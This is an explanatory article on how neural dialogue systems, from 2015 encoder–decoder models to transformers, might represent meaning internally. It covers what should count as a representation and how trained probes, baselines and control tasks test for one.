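# Where Meaning Is Represented Inside Neural Dialogue Systems

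## How a conversational model turns a query into a reply

A neural dialogue system is a computer program that converses using an artificial neural network, a large collection of numbers called weights, which training adjusts using examples of text. The program converts a user's message into lists of numbers, puts those lists through many rounds of multiplication and addition, and converts the result back into words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. Because everything between the message and the reply is arithmetic, researchers have asked whether some of the intermediate numbers represent what the message means or what the reply will say, and whether anyone can identify them.

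To ask where a dialogue system represents meaning, readers first need to know something about how it produces a reply, a process that has changed a good deal since 2015. This section follows that process through one short exchange, in which a user asks "What is the capital of France?" and the system replies "The capital of France is Paris."

### One vector for the whole query

Around 2015 a typical neural chat model consisted of two networks joined end to end, an encoder for the user's message and a decoder for the reply. The design came from machine translation. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, trained an encoder to take in an English sentence and a decoder to produce the French one. Both were recurrent networks. A recurrent network keeps one running list of numbers, its hidden state, and recomputes that list at every word from the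 new word and the previous state. When the English sentence ends, the encoder's final state passes to the decoder, and nothing else does. Call that final state v, the input words x₁ to xₙ and the output words y₁ to yₘ. The decoder then computes

p(y₁, …, yₘ | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | v, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The input words enter the right-hand side only through v. In this system, v was 8,000 numbers long regardless of the sentence's length.

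Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, kept the design but trained it on conversation, with one line as the input and the next as the target. Given the question about France, the encoder would update its state at each word, starting with "What", up to a symbol that marks the end of the message. The decoder starts from that state, gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and outputs one of them. That word becomes the input for the next step, and the process repeats until the decoder outputs its own end symbol. Vinyals and Le trained one model on chats from an IT helpdesk and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The film model answered correctly that the sky is blue and that a cat has four legs, but it also answered that a spider has three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two.

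The encoder's state at the end symbol, they wrote, "can be viewed as the *thought vector*", since it stores the information in the sentence. (A vector is an ordered list of numbers.) Others were using the phrase that spring. "I think you can capture a thought by a vector," Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, says in The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015). A week later, a review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) used the same term for the encoder's final state. According to the review, if translation through such a vector works, that casts serious doubt on whether understanding a sentence needs anything like symbolic expressions and rules of inference.

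One argument for the name is that the query can influence the reply only through v. Another is based on training: because a translation is a paraphrase, Sutskever and colleagues expected the translation task to push sentences with similar meanings towards similar vectors. To check, they projected the vectors for a few short phrases into two dimensions and plotted them. Phrases that differed in word order, and so in who did what to whom, were separated, while active and passive versions of the same statement were fairly close together. The sample was small and hand-picked, though, and the training argument is weaker for chat, where a reply such as "Paris" does not paraphrase the query "What is the capital of France?"

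Vinyals and Le's own transcripts also give some reason for doubt. Asked "what is your job?", their model answered that it was a lawyer; asked next "what do you do?", it answered that it was a doctor. If the vector captured a question's meaning, two questions with nearly the same meaning should have led to the same answer. The exchange can't show whether the fault lay in the encoder's vector or in the decoder's use of it, and researchers later trained classifiers on such vectors to find out what information they contained. Knowing that the information had to be in the vector didn't make it readable, and *Decoding The Thought Vector*, an essay on encoder–decoder networks, describes the encoder's output as "an incomprehensible array of numbers".

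### Attention and the end of the single vector

A vector of fixed length has to hold a long sentence in the same space as a short one. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was holding translation back, and they stopped throwing away the encoder's intermediate states. Their encoder keeps one vector hⱼ for each input word j. It runs over the sentence in both directions, so hⱼ carries information about the whole sentence but mostly about the words around j. Before each output word i, the decoder computes a score eᵢⱼ for how well its current state matches each hⱼ, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum:

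αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

With this mechanism, called attention, the decoder gets a new vector cᵢ for each word it produces, instead of one vector v for the whole reply. A chat model with attention could draw mostly on the vectors at "capital" and "France" when it produces "Paris", and on other positions for the rest of the sentence.

Adding attention to the same kind of network raised its translation score from 17.82 to 26.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. One test sentence concerned a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The network without attention got halfway through the sentence and then rendered this phrase as *en fonction de son état de santé*, "according to his state of health". The vector had kept the ideas of status and health but not the correct relation between them.

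The bottleneck was tighter in some systems than in others. Sutskever and colleagues found that their network handled long sentences well without attention, provided they fed in the English words in reverse order. Their network represented a sentence with 8,000 numbers, while the one in Bahdanau and colleagues' comparison had 1,000 hidden units, which may account for some of the difference. When Vinyals and Le tried attention on film dialogue, it did not significantly improve next-word prediction, perhaps because lines of film dialogue tend to be short and there was little to compress. Even when attention doesn't raise a score, it changes where meaning can be represented. Once the decoder can consult every position, the information can, as Bahdanau and colleagues put it, "be spread throughout the sequence", and no single vector has to contain the query.

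### Designs that give content a fixed place

Engineers who built systems for booking tables or flights decided in advance where the meaning would be stored. *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (Chen, Liu and colleagues) describes the usual pipeline. One component parses the user's words into predefined slots, a state tracker combines them with the earlier turns, a policy picks the next action, and a generator puts the action into words. The tracker outputs a table that anyone can read. In an example from *Neural Belief Tracker* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016), a user wants a cheaper restaurant and the state becomes price=cheap. The system asks what kind and where, the user answers "Thai food, somewhere downtown", and the state becomes price=cheap, food=Thai, area=centre.

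Mrkšić and colleagues' tracker is itself a neural network. For every slot and value on the designers' list, it computes one vector for the user's utterance and one for the candidate pair, multiplies the two entry by entry, and passes the result to a yes-or-no classifier. Another term accounts for the system's last move, so that "any" counts as an answer about price if the system has just asked about price. With this method, the tracker can match "I'm looking for good pizza" to food=Italian without the word "Italian". The vectors inside are no easier to read than a thought vector, but the state is readable because people wrote the list of slots. A restaurant tracker cannot record a question about the capital of France until somebody adds a slot for countries and another for what the user wants to know about them.

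In *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (2017), Serban, Sordoni and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary decoder settles the topic of its reply only when it reaches the first word that depends on the topic. Before generating any words, their model uses the conversation so far to compute the mean and variance of a normal distribution, from which it samples a vector z, the latent variable. It then generates the reply word by word with z as an extra input. They intended z to represent the high-level content (topic, the speaker's goal, sentiment) and leave the wording to the decoder. During training, z is sampled from a distribution computed by a second network that has access to the real reply, and a penalty keeps this distribution close to the one computed from the conversation alone.

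Before producing the first word, the model computes a vector meant to represent what the next utterance will be about. This worked in part. In long conversations, human judges preferred the model's replies to those of a plain recurrent network, by 41.9% to 36.8%. In short ones they preferred the plain network, by 42.5% to 32.3%, which Serban and colleagues attribute to the plain network's tendency to give bland replies that suit almost any context. Cao and Clark also got more varied replies from a dialogue model that captures the range of possible answers to one input.

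Serban and colleagues gave the decoder a separate summary of the conversation as well as z, so z never held all the context. When they removed the summary and all the context had to pass through z, the model did worse. Although z was designed to hold content, it had no labels, so they had to inspect the vectors afterwards to learn what it encoded. They found that it separated "how are you" replies from "thank you" replies, and Spanish and Dutch from the rest.

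### The transformer

Today's chat models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It relies on attention throughout instead of a recurrent state. The system first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "What is the capital of France?" becomes seven tokens, one for each of the six words and one for the question mark. Each token has a position, where the model starts with a vector that it looks up for that token. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton gives the example of the word "cat", which the model converts into a big vector that captures a lot of information about the word. In a large model, the vector has several thousand entries.

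The model then runs through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer has two parts, and each part adds something to the running vector x at every position:

x ← x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x ← x + feed-forward(x)

The running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer takes the current sum as input, computes an update and adds it, so a pattern added by layer 5 is still available at layer 30 unless a later update cancels it. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token position. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text, whereas the weights are the same for every conversation and store whatever enables the model to produce "Paris" in answer to this question.

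The attention part moves information between positions, using the same kind of weighted sum as Bahdanau and colleagues, but within a single text and at every layer. At position i the model computes a vector qᵢ, and at each position j up to and including i it computes a vector kⱼ and a content vector. (The field calls q a "query", which is unrelated to the user's question.) The weight on position j is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where qᵢ · kⱼ is the sum of the products of matching entries and d is the number of entries in each of these vectors. The update at position i is the weighted sum of the content vectors. Each layer does this many times in parallel with different weights. The feed-forward part then transforms the information at each position separately.

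Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The activation at "France" can therefore include information about "What is the capital of", but nothing about the question mark or anything later. Only the last position has access to the whole question, but the design does not require the model to collect all the information there, because later positions can still attend to the earlier ones.

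After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the activation at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix holds one vector per token, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the activation. The program converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, and repeats the whole procedure with that token added to the text. In the example, the first pick is "The". Four steps later, the text ends in "The capital of France is", and "Paris" should get by far the highest score. The output doesn't show whether anything inside the model already represented Paris when it produced "The".

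A conversational model processes a conversation as one long text, with special tokens marking the turns. In the simplest layout, one token opens the user's turn, one closes it, and another opens the assistant's turn. The model computes the first word of its reply at that last token. The token has no meaning as a word, but its activation must contain the information needed to start an answer to whatever came before.

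A transformer is first trained to predict the next token of enormous amounts of text. After this stage alone, it might well follow the question about France with "What is the capital of Germany?" instead of answering, because questions like that often come in lists. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations with the turn markers in place, then use reinforcement learning to raise the probability of replies that score well with human raters or automatic checks. Many current models also learn to generate working text before the visible reply, using the same token-by-token loop. Post-training changes the weights, and therefore the activations, but it doesn't normally add a component for understanding the user.

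### Concepts as directions

A model's activations are a list of several thousand numbers. Most research on how they might represent France, or the idea of a capital city, works with directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers, which is a little more general than a single number that stands for France and goes up when France is the topic.

Three numbers are enough to show the idea. Say the activation at the end of the question is a = (3, 1, 2), and say that the pattern d = (0.6, 0, 0.8) is strong whenever a text is about France. The strength of d in a is the dot product:

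3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4

Subtracting 3.4 times d from a removes France and leaves (0.96, 1, −0.72), in which the strength of d is zero. Adding 2 times d to a instead strengthens France, giving (4.2, 1, 3.6), in which the strength of d is 5.4. Now suppose a second pattern, e = (0.8, 0, −0.6), represents capital cities. Its strength in a is 1.2, and it is still 1.2 after the subtraction because d and e are at right angles. France can therefore be removed without affecting the capital-city pattern, even though the first and third numbers contribute to both concepts and neither represents France alone.

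An activation made up of three numbers allows only three directions at right angles to one another, but one made up of several thousand allows vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model could therefore, in principle, represent many concepts separately in one activation, with slight interference between them.

The claim that concepts behave like this is empirical, and in 2015 the evidence for it came mainly from vectors for single words. LeCun and colleagues noted that training on next-word prediction gives Tuesday and Wednesday very similar vectors, and Sweden and Norway too, though nobody specified the features they share. In The Guardian, Hinton gave the example that subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy gives Rome, as if one direction led from any country to its capital. Those vectors represent words on their own, but the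 activation at "France" in the fortieth layer of a chat model depends on everything before it in the conversation, and it may or may not be as orderly.

In a model with 60 layers, the France question and its three turn markers produce 600 activations before the first word of the reply appears. The designers did not assign any of these activations to represent meaning or the topic of the next utterance. If some pattern among them represents what the user asked or the answer to come, it formed during training, and researchers need a way to recognise it in order to find it.

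## Deciding what would count as a representation of meaning

Most of those 600 activations depend on the question in some way, so a researcher who looks for a pattern that accompanies France will find one, and probably many. Such a pattern may not represent France, and it is safer to decide what would count as representing it before seeing the results. Ordinary usage in machine learning is little help, because engineers often call any intermediate activation a "representation". *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) quotes the philosopher William Ramsey, who calls this habit "an utterly vacuous outlook".

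### Vehicle and content

A representation has a vehicle, which is the physical or numerical state that represents something, and a content, which is what that state represents. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates the difference with the letters "barn", which mean a farm building in English and a child in Swedish. The letters are the vehicle, and their content depends on the language being used.

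In a transformer, a natural candidate for the vehicle is the activation at some layer and position, or the strength of one direction in it. A researcher can identify a vehicle by its layer and position, but has to argue for its content, and a single activation isn't enough to argue from. Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it, so she takes the vehicle to be the whole set of activations that a component produces across many inputs. The list (3, 1, 2) isn't about anything on its own, but it becomes evidence about France if other questions about France give similar strengths along some direction and questions about Italy don't.

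One vehicle can carry several contents at once, since the directions for France and for capital cities can share the same numbers. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a single network may also contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. If so, a search that looks only for directions could miss some contents.

Shea insists on real vehicles partly because they lead to predictions about errors. If a model's state at layer 20 represents Finland instead of France, later layers should make a matching error, moving towards Helsinki instead of Paris, while earlier layers remain correct. Someone who attributes contents to the model only as a convenient summary of its behaviour has no reason to expect this pattern.

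### Why correlation is too weak

The loosest standard requires only that an activation carry information about the content. The usual measure is mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Z is a property of the input, such as the country a question is about, and h is the activation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after. If questions are equally likely to be about France, Italy, Spain or Japan, H(Z) is 2 bits. An activation that identifies the country carries all 2 bits, while one that only separates Japan from the other three carries about 0.81 bits.

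By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*. The standard also gives a single state far too many contents. The activation at "France" correlates with the country, but also with Paris, the euro, a capital F and a six-letter word. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without a criterion that fixes content, researchers risk mistaking spurious correlation for representation.

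Correlation doesn't allow for error either. Baker and colleagues imagine a person who wears prism glasses that flip the image and so reaches left for an object on the right. Misrepresentation is the natural explanation for the mistake, yet this person's visual states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's.

The bigger difficulty for neural networks is that a system may carry information without using it. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but people don't use that information to navigate. Transformer activations preserve most of the input text, so a flexible enough classifier could extract almost any property of the query from them. Information can also be in a form that later stages can't easily use. Baker and colleagues note that the retina's output contains information about which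 object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process it further before the object's identity is easy to decode.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

Harding proposes that a set of activations represents a property if the activations carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. She tests for information with a probe. If the probe predicts the property well enough on inputs outside its training set, the activations must carry at least a certain amount of information about it, because the probe's average loss cannot fall below H(Z | h), the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activations are known.

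Testing whether a model uses information requires an intervention. The researcher reduces the information about one property, changes the rest of the activation as little as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding discusses a model that has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the researcher removes the information that the subject is singular, both should move towards 50%. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also count as worse performance, but it would not be evidence that the model had been using that information, because the singular verb would still have a probability of 99%. Similarly, removing the information about France should lower the probability of "Paris" and raise the probabilities of "Rome" and "Madrid", while the reply remains a grammatical sentence about a capital.

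Her example of misrepresentation concerns BERT, a 2018 Google language model, used to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, the researcher changes the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, keeping other properties constant. If the explanation is right, BERT should become more likely to accept the sentence. A model with no information about parts of speech would also make mistakes, but it would have no representation of parts of speech to correct.

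Harding draws these criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and uses Shea's account to show how they work together. The simplest case is a toy machine that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. One component, r, correlates with the machine's position, and another, t, correlates with the position of the source. A third component computes the remaining distance, δ = t − r, which determines the machine's speed. If t = 7 and r = 2, the machine has 5 units to go. If light falls on the workbench from one side, r also correlates with brightness. But position directly explains how the machine reaches the source, while brightness explains it only with the added fact that brightness varies with position.

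For Shea, a correlation gives a state its content when it directly helps to explain, in an "unmediated" way, how the system performs its task functions. Task functions are outcomes that the system produces under varied conditions and that a process such as evolution or learning has stabilised. Suppose an activation in a chat model correlates with both France and six-letter words. When the model answers "Paris" to a question about France's capital, the correlation with France helps to explain the answer and the correlation with six-letter words doesn't. If the user asks how many letters "France" has, the reverse is true.

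Content may therefore depend on the task, and Harding builds the task into her criteria. Yetman objects that a representation should explain behaviour across tasks, as a map of Toronto helps a visitor travel between any two points in the city. By that standard, an internal state that represents France should also affect the system's answers when the user asks about the country's currency or neighbours.

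Yetman also leaves misrepresentation out of the definition, because a map that is right only about the highways still serves a driver who stays on them. That may be a good reason, but testing for misrepresentation is still useful in practice. A model that wrongly answers "Helsinki" may have represented the wrong country, or it may have represented the right one and retrieved the wrong capital. One way to find out is to correct the state suspected of encoding the wrong country and check whether the answer becomes right.

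### Stricter standards for belief

Representing France is less demanding than taking something about France to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four requirements for a belief-like state, which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about claims that the model ought to know.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic, and gives the same verdict when only the wording changes.
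- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in choosing what to output.

Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and use corresponds to her use criterion. Use is harder to check because true beliefs help a model whether it is trying to inform or to deceive. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate misrepresentation criterion redundant because any state that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly.

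Harding's list has no counterpart to coherence and uniformity, and an earlier failure shows why they are worth adding. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

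A user's question is neither true nor false, so accuracy doesn't apply to it directly. The other two additions do apply, so a state that represents what the user asked should persist when the question is reworded, and the method for decoding it should work for questions about medicine as well as cities.

### What makes a state abstract

Researchers often describe a state like that as abstract, a word that needs a definition an experiment can apply. A state is abstract if it stays the same when the wording, language or format of a message changes but the meaning doesn't, and if it changes when the meaning does, even though the words barely differ. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) expresses the stable half as an equation:

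P(z + v) = Pz

Here z summarises a model's activations for a text, v is the change that rewording makes to z, and P is a projection, an operation that keeps some directions and discards the rest. The equation holds if P discards whatever rewording changes. P could satisfy it without representing anything, by keeping only a direction that has the same strength in every text, so P must also give different results for texts with different meanings.

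The table compares the query "Which teams had France beaten?" with five versions of it. The overlap column gives the number of distinct words a version shares with the original, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

| Version | Query | Overlap | If the state follows meaning | If the state follows words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Who had lost to France? | 0.25 | Match | Mostly differ |
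| Translation | Welche Mannschaften hatte Frankreich geschlagen? | 0 | Match | Differ |
| Negation | Which teams had France not beaten? | 0.83 | Differ | Nearly match |
| Change of referent | Which teams had Italy beaten? | 0.67 | Differ | Mostly match |
| Same words reordered | Which teams had beaten France? | 1 | Differ | Match |

The comparison has to be made at a token where the model has access to the whole query, such as the one that opens the assistant's turn, rather than at "France", whose position varies between versions.

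Even if the model represents meaning, its activations for versions with the same meaning needn't match completely. The German version should leave some trace of German, if only because the reply ought to be in German. The altered versions also keep much of the original's meaning. A direction that represents France should be about equally strong in every version except the one about Italy, whereas a pattern that represents who beat whom should stay the same in the paraphrase and the translation but change in the reordered version. The researcher therefore has to specify which content they are looking for before deciding which versions should match. A match between the original and its paraphrase could also reflect their shared answer instead of the meaning of the question. Researchers can test for this with questions that share an answer but not a meaning, such as "What is the capital of France?"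 and "Which city is the Louvre in?", since the answer to both is Paris.

Whether activations "match" also has to be judged against a baseline. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), paraphrases produced similar activations across wide ranges of layers, while randomly paired sentences had zero similarity at every layer. But paraphrases usually share some words, so this contrast alone can't rule out word overlap as the explanation.

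*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by measuring how far two models agree about which sentences are similar. With intact sentences the score was 0.47. Paraphrasing the sentences for one of the models lowered it only to 0.44, but scrambling their words lowered it to 0.22. In the first layer, scrambled sentences aligned better than paraphrases. Scrambling mostly destroys a sentence's meaning without giving it a different one, so these figures are evidence against word overlap alone as the explanation, but they can't separate meaning from sentence structure. The reordered question in the table is a harder test because it is still grammatical but has a different answer.

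*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that a direction extracted from one language could add or remove negation during translation, and that it still strongly controlled negation in other languages.

### Whether the standard is arbitrary or too easy to meet

All of this could look like stipulation. Baker and colleagues admit that there may be no concept of representation that even they can all agree on, and Harding lets the threshold depend on what the researcher wants to explain. According to Shea's summary in a reply to her, the philosopher Frances Egan argues that his account contains a pragmatic element he hasn't recognised and gives content no role in explanation. In his book, Shea defends the account by arguing that content depends on which correlations causally explain the system's success, and that those causal facts hold whether or not anyone is interested in them.

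An experimenter may not need an agreed definition of "representation". People who disagree about the word can still agree, before the experiment, on which of the five versions should match and what should happen to the reply when someone alters the state.

A mathematical result supports the worry that the tests are too easy. Many intervention studies rely on causal abstraction, in which the researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be carrying out and pairs each intermediate value with some part of the network. The researcher then replaces that part's activations with those from a run on a different input. *Parasite Features* (2026) sets out a strict version, in which the network and algorithm are equivalent only if, for some set of neurons, they give the same output after every such swap. Looser versions let a learned function extract the value from wherever the network encodes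 it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if this function can be arbitrarily complex, nearly any network matches any algorithm. In its experiments, even networks that couldn't perform the task matched the algorithm almost perfectly.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) is inclined to accept such mappings, on the grounds that they make it possible in principle to control the network. That may be a reasonable view of what implementing an algorithm means. But a mapping is very weak evidence that a model represents the user's question if it would work just as well for a network that can't answer the question.

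It helps to keep probes simple. Harding suggests restricting them to plausible stand-ins for what the later layers do, for instance by requiring them to be linear and no larger than necessary. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proposes generalisation as the missing constraint, and *Invariant Atoms* (2026) shows that this constraint can be hard to meet. It fitted features meant to ignore wording, leaving out whole kinds of rewording, then tested the features on the kinds it had left out. The features worked well on unfamiliar questions and passives, but on simplified and verbose rewordings they kept only about 60% to 69% of their selectivity for meaning, a good deal less than a test on familiar kinds of paraphrase would have suggested.

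Even simple systems can meet a strict standard. Shea excludes a plant root that grows towards water, because it responds only to the concentration beside it, but he allows that a thermostat combining a light sensor with a heat sensor may have representations. A chat model could therefore meet the criteria without understanding anything in a richer sense. Whether its states are about France or only about the word "France" is a separate question, but the criteria do determine which experiments are relevant to which claims.

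| Criterion | What has to hold | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Activations vary with the content | Train a probe and score it on new inputs |
| Use | The model relies on that variation | Weaken or replace the state and look for the predicted change in the reply |
| Possible misrepresentation | The state can be wrong about the input | Correct the state behind a wrong reply and see whether the reply improves |
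| Accuracy | A belief-like state is mostly right where the model should know | Compare decoded verdicts with settled facts |
| Coherence | Verdicts fit together | Decode negations, conjunctions and rewordings of the same claims |
| Uniformity | One decoding method works across subjects | Fit the method on one subject and test it on another |
| Abstraction | The state follows meaning and not wording | Compare activations across the five versions of a query |
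| Generalisation | The finding does not depend on the fitting data or a complex mapping | Hold out whole kinds of rewording, and try the method on a network that cannot do the task |

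## Reading meaning with trained probes

Researchers usually test whether a model's activations carry information about some property of the text by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts the property from the activations. Probes of chat models around 2020 gave discouraging results, but it is easy to read too much or too little into a probe's score.

### Training a probe

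A researcher can follow six steps to test whether a chat model represents the kind of answer a user wants, such as a place, a person or a number.

1. Freeze the model, so that its weights stay fixed and all the learning happens in the probe.
2. Choose the property and label some examples. "What is the capital of France?" gets the label "place".
3. Run each question through the model and save the activation at a chosen layer and token position.
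4. Train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the saved activations.
5. Test it on questions whose wording differs from anything in the training set.
6. Compare the score with what the same classifier achieves without the model's help.

For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the user wants a place, a linear probe computes

p(place | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. Training adjusts w and b to raise the probability of the correct labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. w is a direction in the activations, and the probe measures its strength. For the invented activation (3, 1, 2) from earlier, with weights of (0.6, 0, 0.8) and b = −2, the sum is 3.4 − 2 = 1.4, and σ(1.4) gives a probability of about 0.80. If there are several categories, the probe has one list of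 weights for each and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

How much a probe's test score proves depends on what data the researcher held out of training. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorted its scenarios into eight types, trained each probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. Garg (2026) shows the difference this can make in *How High Is 0.6?*. Marks and Tegmark had trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, including statements about which of two numbers is larger. Garg found that a classifier using only the letters and words of these number statements, without a language model, was right at least 97% of the time. When trained on the number statements and tested on statements about Spanish–English translation, the same kind of classifier scored 49%, no better than chance, while the published probes scored 97%.

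These probes had trouble with negation, as Azaria and Mitchell's had. Probes trained only on affirmative statements about cities scored 75% on negated ones with a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 37% with the 70-billion-parameter version.

### Choosing the classifier and the activations

The main alternative to a linear probe is a multilayer one, which transforms the activation before classifying it:

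p(y | h) = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, g replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax converts scores to probabilities. A multilayer probe can detect, for example, that exactly one of two patterns is present. A linear probe can't, so it will miss a property that the model encodes in such a way. But the extra flexibility also lets a multilayer probe compute the property from information that the model never combined.

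The researcher also has to decide which activations to use. Averaging over all the tokens covers the whole message but mixes information from different positions, while the activation at a single late token contains only what the model has moved there. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) tried both at four layers of a Qwen model and chose among the eight combinations using validation data, which is kept separate from the final test data. Choosing the best of eight on the test data would inflate the score.

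Using a single token also lets the researcher control the wording around it. If every question ends with the same sentence, the final token is always the same, so any difference in its activation must come from earlier text.

### What a score has to beat

A query's meaning can often be inferred from its words alone. The simplest test for this is a word-average baseline, in which the researcher averages a fixed vector for each word, ignoring word order, and trains the same classifier on the result. Another baseline uses an untrained model with the same design but random weights. This baseline can be surprisingly strong because random layers mix information about the words but discard little of it. In an experiment on identifying parts of speech, a classifier reached 96.3% accuracy using a recurrent network whose upper layers were random, compared with 97.2% using the trained version.

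In a made-up example, a researcher trains a probe to detect whether a question asks for a place, and tests it on two sets of 1,000 questions, half of which ask for one. The first set contains ordinary questions, such as "Where is the Louvre?" The second contains questions with misleading wording, such as "Who runs the city where the Louvre stands?", which includes the words "city" and "where" but asks for a person.

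| Input to the classifier | Ordinary questions | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess one label) | 50% | 50% |
| Average of the word vectors | 90% | 54% |
| Activations of an untrained model | 89% | 53% |
| Activations of the trained model | 92% | 88% |

On ordinary questions, accuracy is 92% with the model's activations and 90% with the word average, both far above 50%. The activations' gain of only 20 questions in 1,000 is little evidence either way about whether the model represents what the user wants, because the word average left so little room for improvement. The misleading questions are a much better test, and there the gap is 34 points.

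Garg proposes putting this on a common scale. The floor is the score that some simple description of the input can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows:

share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The probe closes 20% of the gap between the word-average baseline and 100% on ordinary questions, and 74% of it on misleading ones. These figures depend on the choice of baseline, so Garg recommends declaring the baseline before looking at the probe's scores.

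### Random labels and description length

A probe with enough capacity can also succeed by memorising. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave probes a control task in which each distinct word was assigned a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

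They tested the idea on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4), which complicated the comparison between layers. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identities, which are easier to recover there.

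Accuracy on random labels depends partly on the activations, however, since the labels are based on word identity, which the activations encode. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that replaces the separate classifier with a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on random labels, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By selectivity, it looked like the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

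Control tasks remain in use, and a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy. Researchers now adapt the random labels to the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all the activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control. In a study of conversations, turn number could be a similar shortcut.

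Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it ends up. They imagine two people who both have the activations, only one of whom has the labels, and ask how many bits it takes to send the labels across. In the version that is easiest to run, the sender divides the labels into blocks. The first block goes without any compression. Both people then train the same probe on everything sent so far, use it to compress the next block, and repeat. The total is

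L = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ₋₁(labels in block i | activations in block i)

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, the sum runs from the second block onwards, and pᵢ₋₁ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block i. A label that the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. If the activations make the property easy to read, the probe becomes accurate after a few examples and the rest of the labels cost very little.

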